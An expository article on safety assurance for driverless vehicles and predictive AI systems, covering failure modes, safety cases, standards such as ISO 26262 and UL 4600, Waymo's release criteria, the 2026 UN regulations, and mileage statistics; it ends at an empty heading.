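# Safety assurance of deployed autonomous vehicles and predictive AI systems

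## What safety assurance means for driving systems and predictive systems

Safety assurance means showing with evidence that a system is safe enough to use and stays so. Engineers have long done this for aircraft, railways and medical devices. They now also have to do it for two kinds of artificial intelligence in daily use: driverless vehicles, and predictive systems, whose scores and forecasts guide decisions in hospitals, public services, banks and weather centres. By September 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was running driverless taxis in 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration had listed 1,016 AI-enabled devices by March 2025 (Guan, Bates and Zhou, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, 2025).

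The standard is "safe enough" because no evidence brings risk down to zero. Engineers call the risk that remains after all safeguards residual risk, and assurance is largely an argument that this risk is acceptable for a stated use. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) sets the aim as avoiding unreasonable risks. The evidence can be a safety case (a structured written argument), a mathematical proof, a controlled test, an accident investigation or an outside audit. It can also come from use, as with the crash reports that companies must file under the Standing General Order, a US federal rule.

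### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements. Validation checks that it does what its users and the public need in real use.

Waymo orders its vehicles with redundant brake and steering actuators, the devices that apply the brakes and turn the wheels. Webb and colleagues describe written requirements for how these perform both normally and with a fault. Suppose, for example, that one requirement sets a maximum stopping distance for the backup brake. To verify it, engineers disable the main brake on a closed track and measure how far the car takes to stop. To validate it, they check whether that maximum is the right one. A limit that is safe on a dry track may be too long on a wet hill behind a cyclist, so the car can pass verification and still be unsafe.

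For hospital software that warns nurses of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, verification would confirm that the software reads the correct laboratory values, recalculates its score on schedule and sends a warning when the score exceeds the agreed threshold. Validation would test whether the warnings identify patients who develop sepsis on these wards, early enough for a nurse to act and without so many false alarms that staff start ignoring the warnings.

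### Driverless taxis and driver assistance

A car that steers itself while its owner watches the road needs different safety evidence from a driverless taxi, even though the two can look alike. The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (anywhere a competent human could drive). At Level 2, which is driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches for hazards and steps in when necessary. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within set conditions and handles its own failures, so anyone on board is a passenger.

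SAE International illustrates the difference with a faulty brake caliper that pulls a car to the left in stop-and-go traffic. At Level 2 the driver notices the drift and corrects it. At Level 4 the system has to detect the drift, correct it and limp on until it reaches a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop at the roadside. The hardware and software that do all this, with no human driver needed, make up an automated driving system, or ADS. (SAE International's own use of the term is a little wider, and takes in Level 3, where a person must stay ready to take over on request.)

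Manufacturers assign a car's automation level themselves. The level shows which tasks belong to the driver and which to the machine by design, not how well either performs them, so a Level 2 driver who ignores the road still has the job of supervising the car. Safety evidence for a Level 2 car therefore has to cover the driver's attention, whereas evidence for a Level 4 car has to show that the machine is safe enough without a supervisor.

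An ADS's operational design domain is the set of conditions its maker designs it for, covering places, roads, speeds, weather and times. All of these conditions must hold at once. SAE International's examples include a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour, and a truck that takes parts from a fenced sea port along one route to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have counted as Level 4 for decades, because barriers keep out almost everything unexpected, so the level alone is a poor guide to how hard the driving is. A claim that a vehicle is safe is incomplete unless it names the domain. Webb and colleagues describe Waymo judging readiness separately for each combination of domain, use and vehicle type, and a clean record in dry Phoenix would be weak evidence of safety in a city with snow. Conditions can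 also change during a trip. When a power failure in San Francisco put out traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked other cars, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

An ADS repeatedly senses its surroundings and plans a path through them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that lidar measures three-dimensional shape with laser light, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust; a stored map supplies the fixed features of the road. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which software combines these inputs, predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car, which a separate onboard check then examines. When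 the software cannot resolve a situation, it sends a request to a person in a remote centre. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote worker sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and clears the car to drive over it. This is remote assistance, because the ADS still does the driving; in remote driving, a distant person steers or brakes. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles and that they only advise. Tesla told a Senate inquiry that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

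### Predictive systems

A predictive system is a model that outputs a score or forecast about a person or event, which someone then acts on. Sepsis alerts are one example. Breast-screening models mark suspicious mammograms, either alongside radiologists or in place of one of the two who would otherwise read each image. Welfare agencies use fraud scores to choose which claimants to investigate. Courts and parole boards use scores that estimate a person's chance of reoffending when they decide on bail or release. Credit models estimate the chance that a borrower will fail to repay. Weather models are also predictive systems, and some now learn from decades of past weather.

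These systems differ in whether, when and how reliably their operators can learn if a prediction was right. A weather forecaster knows the next day whether it rained, and the forecast does not affect the rain. A hospital learns within days whether a patient had sepsis, though by then treatment may have altered the outcome. A breast cancer that a reader missed may not be found until years later. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and a welfare office finds fraud mainly in the cases it investigates.

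### How these systems fail

A failure mode is a distinct way a system can go wrong. Distinguishing failure modes helps because a method that finds one may be useless for another. For example, a bench test can find a weak brake, but even repeated bench tests won't find a missing traffic rule.

| System | Failure mode | Plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Component fault | A brake caliper sticks and pulls the car to one side. |
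| Driving | System works as designed but misjudges the scene | Every sensor works, yet the software takes a person wheeling a bicycle for a stationary object. |
| Driving | Wrong or missing rule | The software handles a stopped school bus like any other stopped vehicle and drives round it. |
| Driving | Failure of remote help | A remote worker gives a wrong answer, or the right answer arrives too late. |
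| Driving | One fault stops a whole fleet | A central computer fails and every car of one operator halts in the road. |
| Prediction | Distribution shift (the data in use differ from the data behind the model) | A hospital uses a model on young adults that its developers built on elderly patients. |
| Prediction | Leaked information in training data | A sepsis model learns from antibiotic orders, which doctors place once they already suspect infection. |
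| Prediction | A target that stands in badly for what matters | A reoffending score predicts arrests, which depend partly on where police patrol. |
| Prediction | Poor calibration (predicted probabilities do not match observed frequencies) | Of the patients with a stated risk of 10%, 20% fall ill. |
| Prediction | Unequal error between groups | A fraud score wrongly flags honest claimants of one nationality twice as often as others. |
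| Prediction | Predictions that change the outcomes they predict | An alert brings early treatment, the patient stays well, and the record shows a false alarm. |

Several of the driving failures have occurred on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Chen, Chu and colleagues recount in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) that the car's sensors detected the pedestrian about six seconds before the collision, but the software kept switching its classification among vehicle, bicycle and unknown object and never produced a reasonable plan to avoid the crash.

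State officials in Austin, Texas, said that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025, but new incidents followed in January, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In one of them, the US crash investigator, the NTSB, found that the car had stopped and sent a remote worker in Michigan a prompt to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, although Waymo maintains that its software can reject bad advice. Six vehicles in all passed the bus, and there was no crash.

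Fleet-wide failure, in which many vehicles stop at once, has no close equivalent among human drivers, and a crash rate per mile would barely reflect it. At the end of March 2026, an outage in Wuhan affected at least 100 robotaxis of the Chinese company Baidu, leaving many of them stuck in the middle of the road. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

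In predictive systems, distribution shift covers three different changes, which Guan and colleagues describe in terms of the inputs X (a patient's readings and test results) and the outcome Y (whether the patient has the disease). The mix of patients, P(X), can change while the link from readings to disease, P(Y|X), stays the same, as in the move from elderly patients to young ones. The disease can become more common, as in an outbreak, so that P(Y) changes although sick patients have the same kinds of readings as before. The link itself can also change, for instance when new clinical guidelines attach a different label to the same readings.

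A shift of this sort can spoil calibration. In an example from the same review, a model developed at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis is used at one where 20% do, and its risk estimates are too low. The overall odds of sepsis are 1 to 9 at the first hospital and 1 to 4 at the second. If patients with sepsis are similar at both hospitals, and patients without it are too, each patient's odds should be 2.25 times what the model's output implies. A patient with a score of 30% then has a true risk of about 49%. The model still ranks patients correctly by risk, which makes the error hard to spot.

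Leaked information is misleading in another way, because it makes the model look better than it is. A sepsis model that uses antibiotic orders will do very well on old records, but it is little use as an early warning because a doctor already suspects sepsis by the time the order appears.

### Why ordinary software testing falls short

Several parts of the method used to test a payroll program do not work for driving systems and predictive systems. That method is simple in principle: a specification defines what the program must output for each kind of input, testers try a selection of cases, and a programmer traces any mismatch to a line of code.

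Nobody can write a full specification of how a driving system should behave. Traffic law covers much of driving, but it is little help in one of Waymo's examples, where a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear. Turning round may still be better than using the clear lane. Risk scores are also hard to check, because a single output often can't be judged right or wrong. If a model gives a patient a 20% risk and the patient stays well, the score was neither. Checking it requires a large group of patients with the same score, to see whether about one in five fell ill.

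Harmful cases are also rare. An engineer may wait a very long time to see another car cut across three lanes of a freeway. Waymo concedes that nobody can find every unusual case on the road, which is one reason it simulates them. Medical test data have the same weakness. A set of several thousand patients may include only a handful with an uncommon form of a disease, so a good average score is almost no evidence that the system works well for them.

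Developers train a neural network on examples, and its behaviour comes from the many numerical weights it learns, which no programmer wrote. Koopman and Wagner argued in 2017 that existing car-safety standards assumed deterministic behaviour and fitted such systems badly, a point that Chen and colleagues take up. Repairs are also uncertain. Guan and colleagues describe "catastrophic forgetting", in which a medical model updated with new patient data gets worse at cases it used to handle, including rare conditions.

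Self-driving companies disagree about how much of the driving to hand to a single learned system. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo says it tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Its own models also learn from data, but they produce intermediate results, such as a list of the objects around the car, which other software can check. Waymo has a commercial interest in this conclusion and published no comparative figures with it. Still, the argument for intermediate results has some force, because an engineer can diagnose a failure more easily after seeing that the software mistook a pedestrian for something else than after learning only that the car did not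 brake.

Both kinds of system can therefore pass their tests and still do harm, but crashes are easier to detect than wrong predictions. A crash leaves a damaged car, often a witness, and sometimes a police report. A wrong risk score often leaves nothing that anyone would recognise as an error. If a model rates a patient as low-risk and the patient dies of sepsis, the record shows a death from sepsis, not a prediction error. An honest claimant flagged by a fraud score may see only a letter announcing an investigation. Guan and colleagues warn that a medical model's gradual decline can go unnoticed without continuous monitoring. They cite research that followed seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities increasingly differed from actual outcomes.

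## Safety cases and the standards behind them

A system can pass its tests and still do harm, so its developer has to explain why its tests, analyses and road records together show that it is safe enough. Developers do this in a safety case, which UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The practice is older than driverless cars. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023), Waymo's account of its own method, traces it to industries that had to set out formally how they would protect people, often after a disaster such as the one on the Piper Alpha oil platform.

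### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a top claim, usually that the system poses no unreasonable risk in a stated setting. The author splits this into sub-claims, and splits those again until each is narrow enough for a test result, an analysis or a record to support it. At each split, the author gives an argument for why the sub-claims, if true, make the claim above them true. Assumptions are conditions the author takes for granted, such as working street lights. A defeater is a doubt that, if correct, would invalidate a step in the case. It may concern the evidence (the test dummies did not look like people to the sensors) or the reasoning (the sub-claims are all true but leave something out).

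Many engineers draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the ends of the branches. Waymo writes its case as tables in ordinary language. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) recommends separating the risk argument, which covers how the design and development process reduce each hazard, from the confidence argument, which covers why anyone should believe the risk argument. For example, a brake test belongs in the risk argument, while the calibration records for the measuring equipment belong in the confidence argument. The paper also recommends explaining the company's private vocabulary and the system's setting, because outside assessors lack background knowledge that insiders take for granted.

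### A worked example: yielding to pedestrians at night

Suppose a company runs driverless cars on lit city streets at up to 30 miles per hour, in dry weather or light rain. It wants to claim that the cars yield safely to pedestrians at night. To yield, a car must detect the pedestrian, decide to give way and stop in time. The company makes each of these a sub-claim, then adds one about faults and one about learning from mistakes.

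| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car detects a pedestrian at least 40 metres ahead. | 300 track runs with dummies in dark clothing, without a miss | Dummies reflect light and laser pulses as people do. | A wheelchair user or someone crouching may look quite different. |
| It judges correctly whether the person will cross, and gives way. | Simulated replays of 5,000 recorded night encounters | The recordings resemble what the car will meet. | People leaving bars late at night may cross less predictably. |
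| It stops before reaching the person. | Brake tests on wet and dry surfaces | Tyres and brakes stay in the condition of the test car's. | Worn tyres lengthen the stop. |
| It stays safe when a part fails. | Engineers disable one sensor at a time on the track, and the car slows and pulls over. | Sensors fail one at a time. | Dirty spray from a truck covers several at once. |
| The company finds and corrects mistakes. | Staff review every case of hard braking near a pedestrian. | A near miss makes the car brake hard. | A car that never saw the pedestrian never braked. |

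The arithmetic looks comfortable at first. At 30 miles per hour the car covers 13.4 metres a second. If the software takes half a second to react and a wet road allows the car to slow by 4 metres per second every second, the stopping distance is

13.4 × 0.5 + 13.4² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 29 metres.

Detection at 40 metres leaves 11 metres to spare.

If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead, the car will hit her at about 24 miles per hour even if it sees her at once, decides correctly and brakes as hard as the road allows. No component has failed, but the track runs put every dummy in plain view, and no sub-claim covers people the car cannot yet see. The company can fill this gap by adding a sub-claim that the car slows down wherever parked vehicles hide the kerb. The car would have to slow to about 20 miles per hour to be able to stop within 15 metres on a wet road, and the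 company would need new evidence that it does.

The detection evidence is also weaker than it looks. A car that missed one pedestrian in every hundred would still have about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a miss, and a city fleet may meet thousands of pedestrians in a night. The assumption about lighting could also fail in a power cut like the one in San Francisco, so the safety case has to cover what the car does when a lit street goes dark. The doubt about learning from mistakes is the hardest to resolve, because the review process misses the most important encounters, those in which the car failed to detect someone. To catch them, the company needs a check that does not depend on the car's own detections, such as a slower, more accurate program that searches the recordings afterwards for people the car missed.

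### Which standard covers which failure

Engineers have written separate standards for the different ways such an example can go wrong.

| Document and edition | Failure it targets | In the night example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in electronic components and their software | The computer that controls the brakes crashes. |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Systems that work as designed but misjudge | Every sensor works, yet the software takes a person in a dark coat for a shadow. |
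| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Gaps in the safety case | The case never mentions wheelchair users. |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Weaknesses in learned components | The training images include few pedestrians at night. |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Problems in the driving system as a whole | Each part meets its own time limit, but the delays add up to a late stop. |

ISO 26262 was written for cars with human drivers. Its users rate a hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how "controllable" it is, meaning whether the people involved could react in time to avoid the harm. A driverless car has no driver to react. Favarò and colleagues point out that the usual ratings do not yet count the vehicle's own ability to avoid the harm, and that the profession is still debating how to include it.

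The Uber crash in Tempe shows why ISO 21448 exists. The sensors had detected the pedestrian, and the central problem was a misjudgement by the software, which a search for broken parts would have missed. Users of the standard look for situations that trigger such misjudgements and try to reduce the number of dangerous situations that nobody has yet identified. The division between the standards isn't strict, since concerns about misjudgement can also change which sensors a company buys. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers deliberate attacks.

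UL 4600 gives assessors criteria for deciding whether a safety case is acceptable, and it also covers topics such as charging, towing and maintenance. Loba and colleagues note that it provides neither a process nor requirements for constructing the argument, so two companies can both follow it and produce very different cases. ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 are the newest of the group, and neither is a full international standard. A draft of ISO/TS 5083 called for an explicit criterion of acceptable risk for each known source of harm, but none of these documents specifies how much risk is acceptable.

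### How Waymo approves a release

In the 2023 account, Waymo sorts hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards come from how engineers built the vehicle, for example when a sensor's placement leaves a blind spot. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from everything else around the service, such as an intruder getting into a car. A hazard in one layer may have a remedy in another. For example, if a parked van hides pedestrians, Waymo can move a sensor or make the car slow down.

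For behavioural hazards, Favarò and colleagues also record what each test method covers, which makes gaps visible. They record how severe the possible harm is, whether the car caused the conflict or responded to it, and whether the test concerns obeying traffic law, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions. They also record whether the system was healthy or degraded, and whether the result describes single events or an average. For example, one Waymo test programme compares Waymo's software with NIEON, a computer model of a driver who is unimpaired and watching the road. The programme covers only conflicts that other road users start, and only when the car's own system is working properly, so other methods have to cover the rest.

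Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, published the twelve criteria that Waymo applies before a release.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards in all three layers and reduced those above a risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
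| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets its written requirements, and the risk from any it does not meet |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the car performs against a benchmark driver when others cause the conflict |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, against an adjusted human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and stranded cars |
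| Rules of the road compliance | How often the car obeys the traffic rules that apply |
| Vulnerable road users interactions | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | Scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how fast staff still discover new ones |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, each rated by its worst plausible outcome |
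| Risk management | Whether staff resolve risks above "very low" on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring of the service, with the power to suspend it |

Each method has an owner, who proposes targets and reports how the new release performed. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board approves the targets before the evaluation begins and makes the final decision afterward.

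The Board also decides how to roll out the release. It can exclude dense fog from the operational design domain, update only a few cars at first, cap the fleet's total mileage, and divide the miles unevenly between cities, since some may have heavier rain. The mileage cap is useful when the crash rate is uncertain. If Waymo has underestimated the rate by half, a fleet limited to 100,000 miles will do far less damage before anyone notices the error than one that drives 10 million.

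Waymo has no formula for combining the results of the twelve criteria, and no criterion outranks the others. Favarò and colleagues defend this by arguing that nobody can yet add such different kinds of risk into one figure. They also write that a single failing indicator seldom amounts to unreasonable risk, although single events have blocked whole deployments in the past. They leave out the targets because they think industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Outsiders can therefore see what Waymo evaluates before a release, but not the results it requires.

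A criterion's usefulness also depends on which situations its owners think of. Waymo had already published its criterion on traffic rules when its cars passed stopped school buses in Austin, which led to the December 2025 recall.

The safety case is separate from this release process. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company uses its safety framework to govern daily work and release decisions, and its safety case to document and challenge that framework. It later uses crash data to check whether the predictions were right.

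### Aurora's framework

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has published a safety case framework that starts with the overall claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the trucks are proficient in normal driving, fail-safe when something breaks, continuously improving as problems come to light, and resilient to misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy. Each of these is divided into more detailed claims.

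Waymo built its case from the bottom up, starting with evaluation methods it already used. Favarò and colleagues argue that this ties the document to what staff really do, whereas a company that starts with an ideal argument must then find activities to fit it. That is a fair point, but Aurora's approach makes gaps easier to see, because they appear as empty branches in a tree. A case assembled from existing methods may overlook a hazard that none of them measures. Waymo's map of what each behavioural test covers partly addresses this problem.

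Neither publication lets a reader check the conclusion. Loba and colleagues observe that Aurora's public version provides no evidence for its claims and serves mainly to communicate with outsiders. Waymo says its 2023 paper is about methods, not results.

### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, voted for the first global regulations on automated driving systems, which centre on the safety case. There are two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because two treaties govern the field. Their technical requirements are very similar.

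A manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of procedures and responsibilities that covers the vehicle from development to the end of its service, and must have it audited. It must also write a safety case showing that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer must show that its test methods, including the simulators, are credible. Once the vehicles are in use, it must monitor them and report what goes wrong. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) lists prompt reports of critical events, follow-up reports within 30 days where the rules require them, and annual safety data. Each vehicle must have a data recorder, and its software may not change how the vehicle drives by learning on its own on the road.

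The texts contain few hard limits. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, quotes requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" and finds no quantitative performance thresholds. In general, the system must at least match a "competent and careful human driver". This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

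It is less clear how to measure this driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal under which manufacturers would explain how they defined the driver. They could use a model of a reference driver, a set of required behaviours or a mixture, with no presumption that one approach is better. This freedom makes sense while the methods are new, but it means two companies could meet the standard by different measures.

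Regulators are still working on how to check compliance. In September 2026, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, and that some assessment provisions match no requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Japan has asked for separate work on end-to-end networks. In the pedestrian example above, such a network may have no separate output for detecting the pedestrian, so its developer may have no easy way to test that sub-claim by itself.

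The two texts also differ in when and where they take effect. Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the European Union, Japan and South Korea. Authorities there approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it, and members recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) issued the formal notice on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of the members object within six months, the regulation will become binding around the end of January 2027. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) gives the delay as "roughly one month", which conflicts with the treaty notice for No. 185. Sandhu and colleagues apply a similar delay to the Global Technical Regulation.

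That second text, No. 26, belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China, and it takes effect in a country only once that country writes it into national law. Canada has consulted on doing so. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China told the UN working group that it was preparing more detailed national rules based on the draft. Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the text into its own regulations. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, usually steps in only when it suspects a defect. NHTSA has begun to update its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and plans to take comments until July 2027. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would widen the agency's powers over driverless vehicles.

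### Three objections and the replies to them

The company that writes a safety case wants it to succeed. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2020 that this invites confirmation bias, because an author with a tree of claims to fill in will look for supporting evidence and stop once each claim has some. Favarò and colleagues concede that the criticism may apply to Waymo's tables too. Their remedy is to add two columns beside the evidence, one for the limitations of each argument and one for the alternatives Waymo considered and why it rejected them. Safety specialists who did not develop the methods write the case, the owners of the methods check it, and another reviewer looks for bias.

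All these reviewers are internal, so they may catch an engineer's blind spot but still share the company's interest in launching. The US consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that a safety case risks becoming an "unreviewed self-attestation" without independent assessment. It wants the agency or outside experts to test the claims. The UN rules provide for similar assessment where authorities approve vehicles before sale, and Waymo has voluntarily brought in the German testing company TÜV SÜD as an auditor. Outside assessors still see mainly what the developer provides, so how well they can test the claims depends largely on whether they can demand raw data and order new tests.

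A second complaint is that "unreasonable risk" has no agreed numerical threshold. ISO 26262 defines it as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", which leaves society to set the threshold. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds a similar weakness in two earlier sets of rules, UN Regulation No. 157 and an EU regulation of 2022. Both use human driving as the baseline but only loosely define the criteria for acceptable risk.

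*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes two ways engineers have proposed to fill the gap. Under "positive risk balance", an automated vehicle must cause fewer injuries and deaths than a modern car with a human driver. Under a French principle known as GAMAB, a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones, so a company's tenth release might have to be at least as safe as both its ninth release and human drivers. To estimate the risk, an analyst multiplies how often each scenario in the operational design domain occurs by the chance of a crash and the harm a crash would do, then adds up the results. The total leaves out the risk from any scenario that nobody thought of.

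*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) puts positive risk balance into a formula:

k × λ(system) < λ(human)

Here λ is the average frequency of injuries at a given level of severity, and k is a factor that sets a safety margin when it is greater than 1. With k set at 2 and a human rate of 4 injuries per million miles, the system's rate would have to be below 2. The condition must hold at every level of severity, so fewer minor injuries cannot offset more deaths. The calculation leaves out collisions that other road users cause and the system could not have prevented. The comparison favors the system unless the analyst also excludes such collisions from the human rate.

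Waymo argues that an average can hide unacceptable behaviour. A fleet could injure fewer people than human drivers do and still pass stopped school buses, so the company judges single events as well as rates. This is a good reason not to rely on a number alone but a weaker reason for publishing none, particularly as Waymo already compares its predicted crash rate with a human benchmark before each release. Consumer Reports similarly considers the UN yardstick sound as a general idea but insufficient without objective criteria that a regulator can apply.

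Safety cases also become outdated as systems change. If the company in the pedestrian example retrains its detection software, the 300 track runs will have tested only the old version. Waymo repeats its readiness review for safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles, but it also uses data from earlier releases that it considers still relevant. A company that reuses evidence this way needs to justify its decision about which evidence still applies.

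Safety performance indicators are measurements that a company takes in daily use and ties to particular claims in its safety case, so that it can notice when the case has gone out of date. If the case is based on one emergency stop near a pedestrian in 10,000 encounters and the fleet records five, someone has to re-examine that part of the argument. Crashes are a late signal, so developers also want early ones such as near misses. Research that the European Commission presented in October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested possible indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large US study of everyday driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and time to collision scored 0.832. The data came from human drivers, and an automated vehicle may get into trouble in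 ways that following distance does not reveal, such as failing to see a pedestrian while keeping a safe gap to the car in front.

### Safety cases for predictive systems

Safety cases are much less common for predictive systems, and most of those that exist are in medicine. England's National Health Service requires a clinical safety case for health software under two standards, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the organisation that installs it. Each organisation must keep a hazard log and appoint a clinician to oversee the work. The standards cover health software in general, from record systems to prescribing tools, and have no specific tests for distribution shift or calibration. AMLAS, a method developed by researchers at the University of York, is meant to fill this kind of gap. It gives developers ready-made argument patterns for a machine-learned component, covering the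 training data, the model and its deployment. Researchers have tried it on an experimental system that recommends treatment for sepsis.

Splitting responsibility for the safety case between maker and user suits a sepsis alert well. The manufacturer can argue that the score is accurate on the patients it tested, but only the hospital can argue that its own patients are similar and that its staff will act on the alert. Unlike a driverless car, which carries out its own decisions, an alert does nothing until someone acts, so much of the argument has to be about people. Fraud scores, reoffending scores and credit models seldom come with a safety case. Banks review their models internally, and public agencies have, at best, an occasional audit.

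## What statistics and formal proofs can show

A safety case usually has to claim that some serious harm is very rare. A company can support this claim by counting how often the harm occurs, which requires no knowledge of how the car works but takes a great many miles of driving. It can instead prove, without any driving, that its car cannot cause the harm, but the proof holds only where its stated assumptions are true.

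### Miles without a death

Suppose a fleet has driven N miles without a death. Let λ be the chance of a death in any one mile, and suppose that this chance never changes. The probability of completing all N miles without a death is then

e^(−λN)

A safe fleet would probably manage this, but a dangerous one might too, with luck. Statisticians therefore look for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λN) equal to 0.05 gives λN = ln 20, or about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about

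3 ÷ N

The same rule applies to the 300 track runs in the pedestrian example and to predictive systems. A screening model that finds all 60 cases of a rare cancer in its test data may still miss one case in 20.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, applied this to driverless cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death for 3 ÷ N to fall to that rate. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a second would raise it to about 578 million.

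All those miles support only the claim that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Stronger claims take far more.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate (no events at all) | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is below the human rate (true rate 20% lower, 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million |

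The last row comes from the formula

N = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (H − λ))²

where H is the human rate and λ the fleet's. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Without the second number the answer for deaths drops to 5 billion miles, but the study would miss a real improvement half the time. Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, small improvements are extremely expensive to prove: a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles. Large ones are much cheaper. A fleet with one-fifth of the human death rate would have a better than 80% chance of proving itself safer than human drivers after about 580 million miles.

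Comparing injury rates takes fewer miles than comparing death rates, because injuries are about 70 times as common and the strength of the evidence depends on the expected number of events. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, by IIHS, the US insurance industry's road safety institute, could therefore compare crash rates after only about 50 million driverless miles.

These calculations assume a constant rate, which in practice means unchanged software and the same mix of roads and traffic. Waymo updates its software often but pools the miles from all its releases, correctly arguing that recent miles make up most of the total and that separating them by release would weaken the statistics. But hundreds of millions of older miles would hide a dangerous fault introduced in last month's release. Kalra and Paddock also treat the human rate as known and fixed, although it fell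 from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, criticises the RAND calculation for ignoring that developers have some idea how safe a fleet is before they launch it. Its author prefers to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence that earlier evidence justified. Suppose engineers see a 90% chance that their cars have one-fifth of the human death rate and a 10% chance that they have twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the chance of the higher rate falls to about 1.5%. If the engineers had initially given the higher rate a 50% chance, it would still be 12% after those miles. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how good the earlier evidence was, as the author concedes.

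### Fatal crashes involving Waymo cars

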